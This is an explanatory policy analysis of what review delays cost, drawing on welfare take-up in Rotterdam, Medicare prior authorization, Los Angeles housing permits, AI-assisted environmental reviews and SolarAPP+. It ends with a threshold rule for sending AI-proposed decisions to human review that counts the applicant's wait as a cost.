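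Most of the differences between groups are too small to rely on. A caseworker who was a week slower reduced take-up by 0.79 percentage points among men and 0.44 among women, but each figure has a margin of error of almost 0.4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference is between people who had not recently been on welfare, whose take-up fell by 0.80 points, and those who had, whose take-up fell by 0.15. The second group may have stuck with their applications because they needed the money more, or because they knew the procedure and expected to succeed.

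People with good job prospects also still have this month's rent to pay. Everyone in the study was applying to a program for people with hardly any money, and the data do not show how those who gave up got by in the meantime. On average, applicants who ended up without benefits worked for about 31 weeks of the following year, but they also spent about 17 weeks on welfare, so some evidently had to come back.

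Studies of other burdens have found different things about who drops out. Vethaak and colleagues cite some in which burdens deter people who could manage without help, and others in which they deter people in greater need, including Deshpande and Li's 2019 work on the burden of applying for US disability benefits. Long waits can also discourage people from applying at all. The Center for Retirement Research's *Long Wait Times Deter Disability Applicants* describes a study by Michaud, Moore and Wiczer in which fewer people applied for disability insurance after waits in their county grew longer. Some may have decided that it wasn't worth stopping work to wait for an answer, which would fit the screening argument. Others may have taken the long waits as a sign that they would probably be refused, which could deter people who qualify. The Rotterdam study doesn't capture the effect of waits on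 whether people apply, because applicants did not know in advance how long they would wait.

Even if the right people give up, waiting is an inefficient way to screen them out because it delays benefits for many others. In Rotterdam, for each person who gave up because their caseworker was a week slower, about 150 others still got their benefits, most of them later than they would have with a faster caseworker. Their wait saved the city nothing on their benefits, since it paid them in full from the date they applied. There is even less reason to expect a gate on AI decisions to screen out the right people. It makes people wait because the system's confidence is low in their case, and someone with two employers and a confusing wage record may need the money as badly as anyone.

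## What waiting does to patients, and what authorization saves

Waiting is a poor way to screen people who apply for benefits, but prior authorization has a better chance of stopping the right requests. The doctor has to explain on a form why the patient needs the treatment, and may not bother if they expect little from it. The patient still has to wait while the payer decides. In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover more than half of the people on Medicare, decided nearly 53 million requests and denied 7.7 percent of them, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026). The plans approved the other 49 million or so, but those patients also had to wait, if only briefly.

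Hardly any of the research concerns gates on AI decisions. Most of it is about payers' ordinary reviews. The better studies compare patients who faced an authorization requirement with patients who didn't, so they measure all of the requirement's effects, including refusals, switches to cheaper drugs and requests that doctors never send, and not just delay. The strongest study, in which chance decided who faced the requirement, is mainly about savings. Most of the evidence on harm comes from weaker comparisons and surveys.

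### Late and abandoned prescriptions

The best evidence of harm concerns cancer patients who were already taking a drug regularly. Kyle and Keating studied Medicare claims from 2010 to 2020 for 11 cancer drugs that patients take at home. Every patient had filled the prescription at least three times in the 120 days before January 1, when plans usually change their rules. On that date, the plans of 2,495 patients began to require authorization. Another 22,641 patients took the same drugs under plans that did not change their authorization rules.

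Patients who faced a new prior authorization requirement for oral cancer drugs got their next refill about 10 days later on average, according to MDedge's *New Prior Auth Policy Tied to Delays, Discontinuation of Oral Cancer Meds*. Their chance of a delay of more than 30 days was 22 percent, compared with 7 percent for patients who did not face the requirement. Within 120 days, 5.8 percent had stopped filling the prescription, compared with 1.4 percent of the others. The risk of stopping was thus about four times as high, or about four more patients in every hundred. Reports of the study usually mention a sevenfold increase, which is a ratio of odds rather than of these percentages.

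This is a fairly strong design, because the patients did not choose when the rule changed and all of them had been filling the prescription for months. But plans may have changed other things on the same January 1, such as what patients pay, which could explain some of the effect. The study also recorded refills, not the course of the disease. Kyle told Harvard Medical School that most patients eventually resumed treatment and that the medical effects of a gap probably differ from drug to drug. Kyle also pointed out that these were established, effective drugs, so there is little benefit in reviewing them. Most of the late refills were therefore much like false blocks, though no AI system had proposed the refills.

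People starting a new drug may have more trouble. Mukhopadhyay, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Authorization Requirements and Prescription Fill Patterns Among Patients With Heart Failure*, followed 2,183 patients in one New York health system. Doctors had prescribed each patient one or both of two types of drug that reduce deaths from heart failure, ARNIs and SGLT2 inhibitors. Between 12 and 14 percent of patients needed authorization. Those patients took three times as long as the others to fill an ARNI prescription and almost seven times as long to fill one for an SGLT2 inhibitor, and they were 2.2 times as likely never to fill the SGLT2 inhibitor prescription.

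Those ratios are large partly because the usual wait is so short. Most patients collect a prescription on the day they see the doctor, according to NYU Langone Health, so even a wait of a few days is many times longer. The patients who needed authorization were younger and had fewer other illnesses than the rest, and more of them were Black or Hispanic or had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues adjusted for such differences but have yet to study copays, the share of the price that patients pay themselves. If plans that require authorization also have higher copays, some patients may not have collected their prescriptions because of the price.

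National pharmacy data show that such delays are common. In a 2026 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Wang and colleagues examined branded-drug prescriptions that insurers had first rejected for lack of authorization. Most took several more days to fill or were denied, AJMC reports. The study did not assess whether the prescriptions were appropriate, so some denials may have been right. It also covers only claims that completed the process. *Access in all areas?* points out that this excludes patients who gave up and prescriptions that doctors never wrote because they expected trouble.

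Another study, by Levy and colleagues in *JAMA*, does include people who gave up. It covers two million first attempts to fill a prescription for a branded drug between 2018 and 2024. Insurers rejected 17.2 percent because they required authorization or wanted the patient to try another drug first, and 14.8 percent because the plan did not cover the drug, according to HealthDay's *2018 to 2024 saw rise in insurance denials for brand name drugs*. After 48.4 percent of these rejections, the patient got neither the drug nor a similar one within 90 days. The others waited 12 days on average, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance Denials For Brand-Name Prescription Drugs Rose Sharply From 2018 To 2024*. The 48.4 percent figure overstates the effect of authorization because it includes drugs the plan did not cover, and because some people never collect a prescription even when the insurer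 pays at once.

Cancer patients face the same rejections when they start treatment. *Most blood cancer patients initially denied coverage for oral medications* (Myshko, 2026) reports that, among 12,134 people with blood cancers, insurers first rejected the prescribed drug for 64.9 percent of those on Medicare and 84 percent of those with commercial insurance. After 90 days, approval had reached 85 percent in Medicare but only 63 percent in commercial plans.

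### Whether patients get sicker

A late prescription matters mainly if it worsens someone's health, and the evidence on that is much thinner. *Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness* (2025), a systematic review in the *American Journal of Medicine*, found 25 studies, which link authorization to worsening disease, avoidable hospital admissions, longer hospital stays and less time free of disease. But the review set out to collect evidence of harm, so it can't show how often authorization spares a patient a useless or dangerous treatment. It concludes that a small number of studies looking back at old records do not adequately quantify the harm, and proposes using insurers' claims data to follow patients after delays and denials.

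In the American Medical Association's latest survey of 1,000 doctors, 26 percent said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event such as hospitalization, permanent impairment or death. This is the figure that appears most often in the political debate. The AMA campaigns for limits on prior authorization, and the doctors surveyed do the paperwork themselves, averaging 40 requests a week. They have good reason to resent it, and so may be quicker to blame it when a patient gets worse. They also can't easily know whether the patient would have been hospitalized anyway.

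Even if every answer is accurate, the survey doesn't show how often such events happen, because 26 percent is a share of doctors, not patients. If 1,000 doctors each send 40 requests a week, they send about two million a year. If each of the 260 doctors had seen one serious event in the past year, the rate would be about one in 7,700 requests. If each had seen one in a 20-year career, it would be about one in 150,000, and if each saw ten a year, about one in 770. The survey is consistent with all three rates. It is good evidence that serious harm occurs, since 260 doctors are unlikely to be wrong in every case, but an agency can't use it to estimate how much harm a review's delay would cause.

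Surveys of patients have a similar problem. In *The Patient Experience of Prior Authorization for Cancer Care*, 22 percent of respondents said authorization had prevented them from getting the care their doctors recommended. The survey used a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach and willing to answer. Patients who had a bad experience may have been the most willing to respond.

### Weeks of delay and cancer deaths

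Studies of cancer treatment offer another way to estimate the harm, because they measure what happens to patients who wait for any reason. Hanna, King and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay*, combined 34 studies of seven cancers, with almost 1.3 million patients. For surgery, each four weeks of delay went with a 6 to 8 percent higher risk of death. They assume that the risk grows by the same proportion with every further four weeks, so that after $w$ weeks it is multiplied by

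$$h^{w/4},$$

where $h$ is the figure for a four-week delay. For breast cancer surgery $h$ is 1.08, so a delay of eight weeks raises the risk by 17 percent ($1.08^2$) and one of 12 weeks by 26 percent ($1.08^3$).

If this formula applied to authorization delays, the 10-day average in Kyle and Keating's study would raise the risk of death by about 3 percent ($1.08^{10/28} \approx 1.03$). Hanna and colleagues assume that 12 percent of breast cancer patients die when surgery is on time, so a 10-day delay for everyone would mean roughly three more deaths per 1,000 patients. That would be a terrible result of a review that nearly always ends in approval.

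But the figure is rough. Kyle and Keating studied gaps in treatment among patients already taking a drug, whereas Hanna and colleagues studied waits to start treatment. Patients may also be waiting for a scan or an operating room during authorization, so 10 days of review may delay surgery by less than 10 days or not at all. The formula covers waits of about four to 16 weeks, and Hanna and colleagues warn against using it to find a safe minimum delay or predict one patient's outcome.

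The link between delay and death may not be entirely causal either. Frail patients often need more preparation before surgery and are more likely to die whenever it takes place. Hanna and colleagues included only studies that accounted for age, cancer stage and either other illnesses or general fitness, but they call the remaining risk of such bias the most fundamental limitation of their work. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because people who survive a long wait may have had slower-growing tumors.

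The effect of delay varies widely between treatments. For radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery, the one good study found no increase in deaths, while a four-week delay in chemotherapy before bladder surgery was associated with a 24 percent increase. A newer analysis of breast cancer alone, *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes*, put the increase after a 12-week delay at 39 percent instead of 26, but results varied far more between the studies it combined than chance would explain. These findings don't apply to back injections or wound dressings. For cancer, a payer should assume that weeks of delay cause some deaths, but should not rely on any particular number.

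### What a lottery for drug plans revealed

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024), the strongest study of savings, uses random assignment in Medicare's drug program. When people with low incomes don't choose a drug plan, the government often assigns them to one at random. One plan may require authorization for a drug that another covers freely, so chance determines who faces the requirement. The study compares people in the same region and year whose plans treated the same drug differently. These people pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so price can't explain much of the difference between them.

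The requirement reduced the number of people using a drug by 26.9 percent. About half of those it deterred took a related drug instead, and the rest took none. Because the substitutes were much cheaper, spending on them offset only 13.5 percent of what the plans saved on the restricted drugs.

Brot and colleagues then simulated a ban on authorization. Drug spending would rise by $96 per person a year, or 3.6 percent, while paperwork costs would fall by about $10. They took the paperwork cost of each request from earlier studies. They describe the $10 as covering both the doctors who fill in the forms and the insurers who process them, but AcademyHealth states that it leaves out the doctors' costs.

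A net saving of $86 is worthwhile only if the drugs people went without were worth less than that. To estimate their value, Brot and colleagues looked at how demand changed when people moved into the subsidized program and their drugs became almost free. If authorization stops only the prescriptions that patients value least, the lost drugs were worth about $56 per person a year, which leaves a net gain of about $30. If it stops prescriptions at random, they were worth about $207, which leaves a net loss of about $121. These figures depend on what people would pay, which is a doubtful guide for people with little money, who may skip a drug they badly need because of its price.

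The study also looked directly for effects on health, but its results were too imprecise to rule out serious harm or a real improvement. The main worry is the people who took no drug at all, and nobody knows how many of them needed one.

The result also doesn't support reviewing every drug. In 2015, plans required authorization for only about 4 percent of prescriptions, though these made up 20 percent of drug spending. When Brot and colleagues simulated extending the requirement to every unrestricted drug, the added paperwork cost more than the review saved. Reviewing a cheap drug that nearly everyone takes for good reason saves little and creates a lot of paperwork.

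Whether the savings depend on the wait matters for a gate on AI decisions. Insurers generally took one to five business days to answer, but Brot and colleagues attribute the savings to the form's questions and the effort of completing it, not to the wait. They also cite Gandhi and Shi's research on physical therapy, where the benefits came mostly from checking requests rather than from the trouble of making them. If that holds for drugs, an insurer that answered valid requests immediately would keep most of the savings. The lottery can't confirm this, because the plans that required a form also made people wait.

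### Ambulance rides to dialysis

Medicare pays for regular, scheduled ambulance rides, most often to dialysis, only if the patient is bedbound or can't safely travel another way. Many people who didn't qualify were getting the rides. Medicare began requiring authorization in three states in December 2014 and added five more and the District of Columbia in 2016. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* (Contreary, Asher and Coopersmith, 2022) compared these places with 13 similar states, using records of 1.7 million people with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers.

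Spending on the rides fell by 77 percent, and total Medicare spending on these patients fell by 2.4 percent. That saved Medicare about $1 billion over five years, far more than the program cost to run, which was less than $40 million a year.

The comparison is weaker than one with randomly chosen states, because Medicare picked several of the states for their exceptionally heavy use of ambulances, which might have fallen anyway. Total spending also fell by more than spending on the rides, $1,530 per person a year compared with $1,136. Either patients used less of other care as well, or spending in the two groups of states was diverging for reasons unrelated to ambulances. The drop in rides is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the $1 billion figure may be too high.

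The study found almost no worsening in the measures of access and health it tracked, though AcademyHealth describes it as finding none. Emergency room visits and unplanned hospital admissions fell slightly. But among patients with kidney failure, the share who needed emergency dialysis in a year rose by 1.4 percentage points from 7.7 percent, an increase of almost a fifth, and the share with scheduled dialysis fell by 0.7 points. Hospital stays for complications of kidney failure fell, but the dialysis figures suggest that some people who lost their ride missed sessions and needed urgent treatment later. Contreary and colleagues recommend finding out who these patients were, since some may have been too frail or too far from a clinic to manage without an ambulance.

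### When Medicare paid first

The strongest argument for some kind of review is the rise in spending on skin substitutes, wound coverings that WISeR also targets. Traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from $256 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, according to a statement that CGS Medicare published. The number of patients only doubled, as JD Supra's *CMS Finalizes Sweeping Reforms to Skin Substitute Payments Amid Rising Costs* notes, so spending per patient rose about twentyfold.

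Private Medicare Advantage plans, which do review such requests, spent $192 million on skin substitutes in the third quarter of 2024, against $2.9 billion in traditional Medicare. The health department's inspector general credited both prior authorization and the plans' price negotiations for the difference, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. HHS OIG's *Medicare Part B Payment Trends for Skin Substitutes Raise Major Concerns* (2025) explains that traditional Medicare often paid doctors far more for a product than they had paid for it, and they kept the difference. Doctors could therefore earn more by using more of the product and choosing expensive brands.

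A review can stop some of that, but so can a lower price, without making patients wait. Medicare changed how it pays for skin substitutes in January 2026, the same month that WISeR began, so it will be difficult to tell how much of any later drop in spending is due to the reviews.

Catheter fraud is a less convincing example than it first appears, because Medicare paid little of what was billed. AcademyHealth cites $10.6 billion in fraudulent claims as a product of a system that "pays first and checks later." US prosecutors allege that a criminal organization bought dozens of medical equipment companies, stole the identities of more than a million Americans and billed Medicare for equipment in their names. Medicare paid only about $41 million of the $10.6 billion, according to the IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025). Private insurers that supplement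 Medicare paid nearly $900 million more.

The authorities stopped most of the Medicare money before it was paid, without requiring doctors to get permission before treating anyone. For this kind of fraud, delaying payment is much better than delaying care. The patients named in the claims weren't waiting for catheters, so checking the bills delayed nobody's treatment, although a hold on payment could still leave an honest supplier short of cash.

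### Where review pays and where delay costs more

Insurers keep the savings from authorization, while doctors do much of the paperwork and patients wait. Each study measures only some of these effects, so nobody can subtract the harm in one study from the savings in another.

| Study | What it counts | Whose costs it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle and Keating | Late refills and stopped treatment | Doctors' staff, and patients whose disease got worse |
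| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Late and unfilled prescriptions | Doctors' staff, and patients whose doctors avoided the drug |
| Brot and colleagues | Drug spending, paperwork and the value of drugs not taken | Patients who waited and then got approval |
| Contreary and colleagues | Medicare spending and patients' use of hospitals and dialysis | Ambulance companies' staff, and patients who paid for other transport |

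The $10 figure in Brot and colleagues' study covers the forms but not the harm to approved patients from the days they spent without the drug, and that omission matters most here. The harm may be very small when a patient can take a similar drug in the meantime, but for a drug with no substitute it could easily outweigh a saving of $30 a year.

Review is most likely to be worthwhile when a service has a record of overuse, costs a lot and can wait without much risk. Scheduled ambulance rides met the first two conditions, but the rise in emergency dialysis shows that some patients couldn't safely wait. Expensive drugs with cheap, similar alternatives are also good candidates. Skin substitutes clearly needed some control, but a better price might have achieved much of it, and patients with open wounds can't wait indefinitely.

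When a patient is already doing well on an established cancer drug, the harm from delay probably outweighs the savings from review, because the reviewer has little left to find out. The same is likely true of the heart failure drugs in the New York study, which reduce deaths and have no generic versions. For patients starting cancer treatment, the balance depends on the drug. Kyle notes that some cancer drugs stay on the market even after later trials fail to confirm that they work. A payer has good reason to question those drugs, but much less reason to delay standard surgery.

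Many services fall in between, and the evidence on them is mixed. A review of Medicaid studies that AcademyHealth cites found savings on restricted drugs in some states and none in others. One study found that prescriptions for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, rose when states stopped requiring authorization, but a larger study covering 23 states found no substantial change. Even so, insurers require authorization for many services. If traditional Medicare adopted one large insurer's rules, a quarter of its spending on doctors' services and outpatient care would need review, and more than 40 percent of its patients would face a request every year.

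## What slow permits cost, and which steps AI speeds up

A slow building permit hurts the applicant, usually a developer, who pays staff, lawyers and loan interest while the city decides, and who may give up. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reforms Spur Faster Housing Approvals in California* (2024), buyers and renters ultimately pay these costs through higher prices. The delay also hurts people who appear nowhere in the application, such as the tenants who would have lived in the building. Unlike a patient waiting weeks for an insurer to approve a drug, they can't complain or appeal, because nobody knows yet who they are.

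The evidence on what slow permits cost comes from ordinary permitting, mostly in Los Angeles, and not from gates on AI decisions.

### The price of land with permits

In Los Angeles County, some landowners get all the permits for a building before selling the land, so the buyer can start work at once. The extra amount buyers pay for such land shows how much they would give to avoid the permitting process. Soltas and Gruber (2026), in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, studied property listings from 1995 to 2024, using a language model to identify lots with permits from agents' descriptions. Simply comparing prices could mislead, because sellers may seek permits for their best lots. Soltas and Gruber therefore used lots that were listed more than once, and compared price changes on those that gained permits with price changes on those that did not.

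Permits raised the price of vacant land by 50 percent, or $48 per square foot. Adjusting for neighborhood changes lowered the estimate by only about six percentage points. The adjustment matters because a neighborhood that was becoming fashionable could have attracted both permits and higher prices. Prices also began to rise only about two years before approval, when listings started to mention pending permits.

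In Soltas and Gruber's model, the premium has two parts:

$$\theta = \frac{r}{q} + \frac{c}{q}.$$

Here $r$ is the yearly return that developers require on their money, $q$ is the chance that the permit arrives in a given year, and $c$ is the yearly cost of pursuing it, as a share of the land's value without permits. The average wait is $1/q$ years. If that wait is three years and developers require a 10 percent return, the first part is 30 percent of the land's value. Paperwork, legal work and other effort would then account for the other 20 points of a 50 percent premium.

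Soltas and Gruber measured the first part by looking at how soon buyers finished building. Permits raised buyers' chance of finishing within four years by 8 to 12 percentage points, from about 35 percent without them. With a required return of 10 percent, this gain is worth a premium of 27 to 45 percent, depending on which differences between projects the calculation adjusts for. Time, including the risk that a project never gets finished, therefore explains about half to nine-tenths of the premium, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that it explains all of it. This comparison is weaker than the price comparison because owners rarely build on the same lot twice, so Soltas and Gruber had to compare similar projects on different lots.

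On a lot of 10,000 square feet, the premium comes to $480,000. If a three-year wait accounts for half of that, each day of delay costs about $220. This is a rough figure for one expensive county, but there are few estimates of the daily cost of delay in benefits and health care.

Some of the premium may pay for reassurance about the lot, because getting a permit can settle doubts about problems such as contaminated soil. The premium was higher in areas with more lead pollution, and Soltas and Gruber calculate that such reassurance could explain up to 40 percent of the premium. If a city approved every application, developers would avoid the wait but would still have to find out whether the soil contained lead.

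Tenants also may not be the ones who pay for the delay, as Pew suggests they are. In Soltas and Gruber's model, landowners bear the cost because developers offer less for land without permits. Permitting accounts for about a third of the gap between home prices and construction costs in Los Angeles, but removing that cost would not automatically lower rents. A typical mid-size apartment building takes 4.2 years there, about twice as long as in Raleigh or Fort Worth. If Los Angeles matched those cities, land prices might rise by as much as 25 percent. That would benefit landowners, though tenants would also gain if faster permits led to more homes.

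### Whether faster approval produces more homes

Gabriel and Kung's *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply* (2024) tracked 2,677 apartment projects that received Los Angeles permits between 2010 and 2022, and simulated the effect of faster approval. Gabriel and Kung have since revised their results, and the newer figures here come from *So Many Forms, So Few Homes*, a summary by California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing. In the simulation, cutting approval times by 25 percent would raise housing production by 13.5 percent just by finishing existing projects sooner, and by 24.6 percent if the extra projects developers would start are included.

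A simple calculation supports the first figure. The average project took 3.9 years, including 652 days for approval. Cutting a quarter of the approval time saves 163 days, so a developer who always started the next project immediately would finish about 13 percent more projects in the same time. The second figure depends on how strongly developers respond to faster approval, which is much harder to know. In the 2024 version, the two figures were 11.9 and 33.0 percent, so the estimated contribution of new projects has since fallen by about half.

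An environmental impact report adds 473 days and a planning commission review adds 189, but many projects need neither. In the simulation, limiting plan checks, in which officials compare the drawings with the building code, to 60 days for every project raises production by 32.8 percent. Ending discretionary review of projects with fewer than 200 homes raises it by 9.2 percent. This is encouraging for automation, because software can check a drawing against a written code more easily than it can settle a dispute between neighbors. But a deadline doesn't add reviewers, and it may achieve little unless missing it has a consequence, such as approval by default.

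Removing a human decision altogether can also save time. In a discretionary process, a public body must vote for a project before the developer can apply for a building permit. With by-right approval, a developer whose project follows the rules can apply directly. *Does Discretion Delay Development?* (Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues, 2023) compared about 350 Los Angeles projects and found that those with by-right approval got their permits 28 percent faster, with less variation between projects. Large projects usually need a vote, which would make the comparison unfair, but a program for housing near public transport let many of them avoid it. Developers still chose which route to take, so differences between the projects on each route may explain some of the difference in speed.

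A California law, S.B. 35, also sped up approval for some housing. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that in Los Angeles, the median approval time was 2.7 months for 18 qualifying projects, compared with about seven months for 11 similar earlier ones.

Faster approval does not always lead to more construction. Soltas and Gruber cite research in which the latest permitting reforms in Los Angeles had little apparent effect on building. In Ireland, according to *Micro-level evidence on housing supply constraints* (2026), the time between getting planning permission and starting work is longer than the planning process. A builder waiting for a loan or a construction crew gains little from an earlier permit.

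### AI in federal environmental reviews

Most federal work on AI and permits concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, such as mines and power lines, before deciding on them. PermitAI, a set of tools for these reviews from the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, can search more than 140,000 past documents, sort public comments and draft parts of a new review. In the laboratory's *PermitAI*, the developers put the time saved at around 50 percent for research, 94 percent for handling comments and up to roughly 15 percent for drafting.

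AI could save experts many hours of work on public comments. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *CommentNEPA* (2025) estimates that experts spend about five minutes on each comment. At that rate, 10,000 comments take 833 hours, and a 94 percent saving would cut this to 50. But the laboratory notes that generative AI is also increasing the number of comments agencies receive, which will offset some of the saving.

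The drafting estimate comes from *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues. For this test, 19 experts on environmental reviews turned sections of published impact statements into 102 writing tasks, each with its own source documents and grading criteria. Three AI agents built by companies mainly for programming then wrote the sections, averaging about 8 to 14 minutes per section. Language models graded all the drafts, and experts graded a selection from 25 of the tasks.

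The experts gave the best agent, Claude Code, an average of 4.1 out of 5, but they saw only the draft that the language models had rated highest for each task. Across all its drafts, the language models gave it about 4.5 for clarity and 3.5 for accuracy. Factual errors are harder for a reviewer to spot in a well-written draft. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria do not fully measure whether a draft would stand up in court.

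OpenAI (2026), which helped design the test and makes one of the agents, reports that the experts thought the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15 percent of drafting time. OpenAI expects the average approval time for federally reviewed projects to fall from months to weeks. Cutting drafting time by 15 percent can't achieve that. If drafting takes a third of a review, the whole review becomes only 5 percent shorter.

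In June 2026, the council that coordinates federal permitting announced about $14 million for more tools of this kind at three agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026). The Army Corps of Engineers will use its share to connect separate steps of its reviews, and expects to save 42,000 staff hours a year. The Coast Guard will replace a system for bridge permits that relies on copying and pasting from applicants' forms. The agency that promotes broadband access expects to shorten its environmental assessments by three to 60 days.

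Emily Domenech, the council's executive director, told Bloomberg Government that the tools replace mundane tasks and leave the review to staff. Officials and technical experts therefore still have to judge whether the analysis is sound and whether the project may go ahead. Faster drafting could lengthen the wait for their review. For example, if AI cuts drafting time by 15 percent and drafters use the saved time to write more, they produce almost 18 percent more drafts. If checking drafts already took 90 percent of the experts' time, it would now take about 106 percent, and the backlog would keep growing.

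Nobody seems to have published how long a finished draft waits for an official to read it, so it is hard to tell whether drafting or sign-off slows federal reviews more. In the Los Angeles simulation, the largest gain came from limiting the time officials spend on plan checks, which suggests that checking and approval are the main bottleneck there.

### Solar permits without prior review

Governments are also trying AI on local permits. Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* mentions projects in California, for permits to rebuild after the Los Angeles fires, and in Minnesota, for environmental permits. The best-measured case of automatic approval, however, uses ordinary software to check plans for rooftop solar panels.

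The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed this system, SolarAPP+, with local governments and the solar industry. A contractor enters the details of a planned installation, and the software compares them with the building code. If the plans comply, the contractor gets a permit immediately. An inspector still checks the work after the panels are up, but the customer does not have to wait for an official to read the plans first.

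In *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)*, Cook, Akar and colleagues (2024) compared SolarAPP+ permits with permits that officials reviewed in the usual way. The median usual review took seven business days, and the median SolarAPP+ review took none. About 13 percent of the usual reviews took more than 30 business days, compared with fewer than 1 percent of SolarAPP+ reviews. Cook and colleagues estimate that the software saved officials about 15,400 hours in 2023, which they could spend on harder cases.

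A typical SolarAPP+ project passed its final inspection 33 business days after the application, compared with 47.5 for other projects. The 14.5-day difference is about twice the median review time of seven days, so skipping that review probably doesn't explain all of it. The seven days exclude the time applicants spend correcting and resubmitting plans, which may account for some of the rest. Installers who use SolarAPP+ may also be faster anyway, and Cook and colleagues did not adjust for such differences. Complicated installations may be ineligible for SolarAPP+, which would also make its projects look faster.

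The time a city saves also depends on how slow its reviews were before. In the pilot, the median review in Tucson fell from 24 business days to less than one, according to the laboratory, now called NLR. Reviews in Pleasant Hill, California, already took less than a day, so the city had almost no time to save.

The inspection results are mixed. In 2023, 35 percent of SolarAPP+ projects without batteries failed at least one inspection, compared with 29 percent of other projects. Without Phoenix, which issued the most SolarAPP+ permits, the rates were 23 percent for SolarAPP+ and 26 percent for the others. In the 2021 data, NREL reported failure rates of 17 percent for SolarAPP+ projects and 27 percent for others, though the difference was not statistically significant. In 2022, it found that SolarAPP+ projects failed 29 percent less often.

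Even if SolarAPP+ causes six more failures per hundred projects, which is the worst figure, the wait for review may not have been worth keeping. Cook and colleagues assume that fixing a fault and repeating the inspection costs about $200, so six extra failures would cost $1,200. A hundred applicants would avoid about 700 business days of review, so each day saved would cost less than $2. Most of the failures with a known cause also involved poor workmanship, which an official could not have seen in the plans. The calculation leaves out dangerous faults that an inspector misses, and inspection records can't show how common those are.

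### The case for slow review

An agency may be unable to restore a wetland after someone has built a road through it, whereas a contractor can come back and rewire a solar panel. This is the main argument for reviewing projects like the road before work begins, even if many of the reviews end in approval. Soltas and Gruber's premium measures what permitting costs developers, but not the damage to neighbors or wildlife that a review prevents.

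The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a conservation group, worries that PermitAI could repeat old mistakes faster. The system does not currently track whether a past review relied on outdated information or whether a court found it inadequate, so a new draft could copy a flawed analysis from an old one. The laboratory could partly fix this by marking documents that courts have rejected. The group's concern about public comments is harder to address. A single letter from someone who hunts in the area may contain a fact that no scientist has recorded, and software that groups thousands of letters by theme could make that fact hard to find.

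Mistakes can also lead to lawsuits. Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises businesses on environmental law, warns that a project's opponents may use an agency's reliance on AI against it, and that it is unclear how far courts will defer to decisions made with AI. The Interior Department requires a "human in the loop" when it uses AI. Domenech does not expect more litigation, because people still make the decisions. That is a reasonable defense against the charge that AI approved a mine, but it would not help much if the official had signed an analysis with false facts.

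The time lost in court can easily exceed the time AI saves on drafting. If AI shortens a review by two weeks and losing a lawsuit delays the project by a year, an increase of about four percentage points in the risk of losing cancels the gain. An agency could therefore save time overall by having experts carefully check an AI draft's facts and citations, even though the check takes time.

Slow reviews can also prolong environmental harm. Agencies write impact statements even for projects meant to reduce it, such as geothermal plants and the restoration of damaged ecosystems. When a review delays one of these projects, the harm continues.

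## Setting the threshold when delay has a cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold rule compares the cost of a review with the harm of a wrong decision, and leaves out the harm of the applicant's wait. Adding a term for the wait can raise the threshold severalfold when the AI system proposes to grant something, but changes it little when the system proposes a refusal. The research on such rules consists of proofs and simulations on topics such as content moderation, medical questions and river temperatures. Nobody seems to have tested one on real benefit claims, so the dollar figures in the examples here are invented.

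### A rule that counts the wait

Suppose an AI system proposes to approve a claim. Let $p$ be the chance that the proposal is wrong, $C$ the harm if a wrong decision takes effect, $a$ the share of errors that reviewers catch, $c$ the cost of a review, $d$ the harm from each day of delay, and $W$ the number of days the applicant waits.

If the gate lets the proposal through, the expected harm is $pC$. If the gate escalates it, the agency pays $c$ for the review, and the errors that reviewers miss still do an expected harm of $(1-a)pC$. The applicant also waits. With probability $1-p$ the claim is valid and the wait does $dW$ of harm. If the claim is not valid, the rule counts no harm from the wait, because the applicant had no right to the money. Escalating is therefore better when

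$$pC > c + (1-a)pC + (1-p)dW,$$

which simplifies to

$$a\,p\,C > c + (1-p)\,d\,W.$$

The left side is the harm that a review prevents on average, and the right side is what the review costs the agency and the applicant. Solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{c + dW}{aC + dW}.$$

Let a wrong grant do $600 of harm, let reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, and let a review cost $20 and a day of waiting $10. The threshold then depends on the wait as follows:

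| Wait for review | Escalate a grant if its risk of error is above |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 percent |
| 5 days | 13 percent |
| 15 days | 27 percent |
| 30 days | 41 percent |
| 60 days | 57 percent |

Reviewing a hundred proposed grants that each have a 10 percent risk of error would cost more than it saves. It would stop eight of the ten expected wrong payments, preventing $4,800 of harm for $2,000 of staff time, but the 90 people with valid claims would each wait 15 days, at a combined cost to them of $13,500.

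The rule treats every day of waiting as equally harmful, although a family may get by on savings for two weeks and then miss the rent. It also assumes that reviewers never turn down a valid claim. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, count reviewers' mistakes in both directions, and these mistakes can matter as much as the delay. If reviewers refuse 2 percent of valid claims, and each refusal does $3,000 of harm, reviewing a valid claim adds $60 of expected harm. This raises the threshold with no wait from 4.2 to 15 percent.

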